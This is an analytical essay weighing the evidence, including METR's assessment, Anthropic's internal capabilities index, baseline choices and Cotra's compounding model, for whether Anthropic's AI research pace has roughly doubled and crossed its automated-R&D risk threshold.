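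In August, Anthropic said in a report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

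In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing required before a public share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the test of dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it already had. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic and did not see the unredacted version.

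### Anthropic's version of the Epoch index

The figure at the centre of this dispute comes from the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the index first appeared in the system card (the safety document that comes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used Epoch AI's method and added its own internal benchmarks. It published the results only as a plot, so outsiders had to read the scores off the plot.

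The web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* summarises how the index places internal and public benchmarks on a common scale. AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only sparse data connect the two groups, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index, although the numbers look similar. Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model on AECI in early December, scored 179.4, while the leader of Epoch AI's index in September scored 166.

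The sparse link matters most when analysts compare developers. Anthropic can run its own models on hundreds of internal tests, but the position of another company's model depends mainly on public tests. An error in the link could raise or lower every outside model relative to Anthropic's.

### METR's estimate and its baseline

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the figures. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and the use of AI. It accepted no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

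On AECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged the pace to be "around twice" what it was before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR staff on the project held this view.

Accounts of the assessment disagree about the earlier period used as the baseline. Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months. Bot Mutiny and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both give March 2024 to October 2025, and *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) refers to the previous year and a half, which fits those dates. The baseline is therefore the 19 months from March 2024, and Cotra's twelve months is probably a loose description.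 The longer period also fits Anthropic's policy better, since it includes more than three generations of Claude models.

Outsiders can check only part of the case, because the public has only one index, a verdict and a list of the kinds of evidence behind the verdict. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

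### How the choices move the ratio

METR's alternative analyses of AECI gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean that almost nothing changed in October 2025, to 2.9, which would put Anthropic far past its threshold.

The ratio changes moderately depending on which of Anthropic's models the analyst includes. The system card for a recent Haiku model, one of the company's smaller ones, gave a ratio of about 1.7. Mowshowitz attributes the rise to 1.9 to the addition of more recent, unreleased internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart in several ways, found that two of the internal models score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

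Including internal models could also distort the trend because of how models are dated. A public model normally goes on a chart at its release, which may come weeks or months after training ends. If an internal model goes on the chart as soon as it exists, it appears earlier than a public model would have. Because all the internal models are at the recent end of the line, this would make the line steeper even if the pace of research had not changed. Dating every model by the end of its training would avoid the problem.

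Including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its improvement since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison understates the acceleration.

Leaving out models can also raise the slope. When dprkay dropped the Mythos models, which are larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and most of the smaller Sonnet ones, the line for the remaining models rose 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Both trends can't continue for long, because Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. In dprkay's view, Opus may be catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's outputs, which would be a temporary gain.

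| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including internal models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku system card, before the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| METR's full range of alternatives | 1.1 to 2.9 |

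Only the interval and the widest range reach two, so the claim that Anthropic has met the first condition depends on rounding 1.9 up or on evidence the public can't see.

### A jump or a steeper line

The last few rows depend on Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a jump on the index worth more than eight months of progress in about two months. One explanation is that Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessors and used more training computation than the trend would suggest. The same analysis notes that, if so, the jump may be temporary and later models may return to a slower pace. It also notes that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own benchmarks than for public ones.

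A single line drawn through an upward jump is steeper than the trend before or after it. Suppose an index rose 15 points a year until October 2025 and then gained 29 points in the next twelve months, which is roughly what METR's estimate implies. The table shows three ways to explain the 29-point gain. In the second and third rows, the jump comes halfway through the year.

| Explanation | Size of the jump | Slope at the end of the year | Expected gain in the following year |
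|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper line from October 2025 | none | 29 points a year | 29 points |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old slope | 9 points | 24 points a year | 24 points |
| Jump, then the old slope | 14 points | 15 points a year | 15 points |

Under Anthropic's definition, all three rows contain nearly two years' worth of progress in one year, so a jump could meet the speed condition. But a jump from an unusually large model would not meet the condition about the cause, and it gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

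Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue to rise quickly after the step. In dprkay's refits, the slope also rises, but to about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one rather than 1.9. These are one reader's fits, made with Claude's help to points read from a chart, and they have no error bars, but they show that the data are compatible with a smaller lasting change.

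METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That weakens the explanation based on Mythos's size, but dprkay points out that METR's statement may apply only to the overall growth rate. Training computation could grow at a constant rate while one model gets far more than others released around the same time.

### Whether 2024 belongs in the baseline

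METR's baseline begins in March 2024, one month before Epoch AI's frontier line gets steeper, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period that came with reasoning models. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress to which AI contributed little. The faster period therefore belongs in the baseline if AI was not yet contributing much.

Matheus Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum that AI coding tools did not cause the 2024 acceleration, because it came at least 18 months before they could have helped. Popst doubts that they sped up any researcher at an AI company before models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Those models date from autumn 2025, almost exactly when METR's baseline ends.

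An analyst who thinks AI was already contributing in 2024 would have to use the slower pace of 2022 and 2023 as the baseline, which would make a large difference for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that the 2024 break raised the slope 1.85-fold, and METR's figure for all developers since October 2025 is another 1.4-fold. Multiplying them gives about 2.6, although the two numbers come from different indexes and are only roughly comparable.

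The choice of baseline may matter much less for Anthropic alone. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist examined each company's best models on the ordinary Epoch index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. The 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's trend did not accelerate until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled, so an earlier baseline would give Anthropic about the same ratio.

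The policy refers to the fastest progress "we've observed" without specifying whose models count. If only Anthropic's own models count, the pace has about doubled. If OpenAI's also count, the fastest earlier rate is the one OpenAI reached after 2024, apparently without much help from AI, and nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's present slope as only somewhat steeper than that. Epoch AI's public index fits the comparison that includes OpenAI, since its frontier rose in nearly a straight line from late 2024 to September 2026.

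### Whether AI caused the rise

A steeper slope does not show what caused the change. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly the old pace of 1 plus 80% of the 0.9 increase.

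Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial AI contribution be plausible. METR's guess easily meets that standard, so the uncertainty about causes matters less for judging whether the threshold has been met than for forecasting.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up has the same cause as OpenAI's earlier one. nostalgebraist notes that nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents were too weak at the time. A similar twofold change at Anthropic could likewise come from large-scale reinforcement learning. The timing is a difficulty, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend. For this explanation to hold, the speed-up would have to come from scaling up that training rather than introducing it.

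Public evidence about AI's contribution is mixed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the code was of equal quality and length, and every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute.

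OpenAI's data are less favourable to the claim of a doubled pace. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a similar effect should appear at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. In OpenAI's November report, researchers' token use had risen about tenfold since July, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This evidence is indirect, because AI could improve the choice of experiments without increasing their number, and the two companies may use their models differently.

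The 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted did not agree on the cause either. By dprkay's count, two of them pointed to hiring, and one of those two ranked it first. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

### From a doubled pace to a compounding one

Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in researchers' work. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from training computation and better methods, and AI speeds up only the methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computation grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

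Better methods require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of each. With computation fixed, doubling output requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. The increase in labour also has to grow over time, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore arrives at about ten times the labour today, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day.

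The result depends heavily on the measured slope. The next table applies the same model to several of the ratios above, with equal shares for computation and methods but without the allowance for used-up ideas.

| Overall pace relative to the baseline | Required pace of better methods | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
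| 2.0 | 3 times | 9 times |

A 2.0-fold increase in overall pace implies that AI provided nearly three times as much uplift as a 1.4-fold increase does. Which figure the chart gives depends partly on whether it includes other developers' models. A twofold labour uplift, the lower limit in Kwa's calculation, would raise the overall pace only 1.2-fold.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the model's tenfold figure. That agreement is weak support, since METR had warned in its review of the February report that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

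Cotra's last step is that better models will speed researchers up more, which will produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The model also includes the main reason for doubt, which is that ideas may get harder to find. AI's contribution would then have to keep growing just to hold the doubled pace, and grow faster still for the acceleration to compound. A year of doubled progress shows that the uplift has been large, but not whether it will grow fast enough to maintain or increase that pace.

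Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw. One is that AI will fully automate AI research soon, and Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence for it, since models are better at research than expected and improving faster. The other is that progress will go on accelerating after that point until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson calls the evidence for this moderate, and divides the feedback loop into three stages:

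1. More capable models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than it seemed, because a moderate rise on the index came with a large rise in labour.
2. More labour produces more research overall. The doubled pace rules out the view that a fixed supply of computation would block any gain, but experiments could still run short of computation later.
3. More research produces more capable models. This link looks a little stronger than before, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came easily.

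Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way, and Davidson thinks the natural explanation is that research effort yields more than people had assumed. If so, the doubt weakens the first link but strengthens the third.

Davidson's remaining worry about the second stage is that much progress may depend on methods that work only at large scale, such as the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. In that case, extra labour cannot replace larger training runs. The flat number of experiments at OpenAI would fit such a limit. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

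Even without compounding, steady progress at the present rate would bring large changes quickly, as the straight-line forecast for 2027 by Lifland and colleagues illustrates. Short-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on the claim that the slope rose. The further claim that it will keep rising matters more for later years.

The first new score since the assessment is close to the existing trend line. On 4 December 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, cited an Anthropic post that scored an internal model at 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At 29 points a year, that lead equals about 12 weeks of progress. Another reader replied that the score was on trend, since Opus 5.5's successors were due to reach 185 by mid-November at the current pace. One model a month later can't distinguish a constant doubled pace from a slowly compounding one, but it doesn't suggest a return to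 the old rate.
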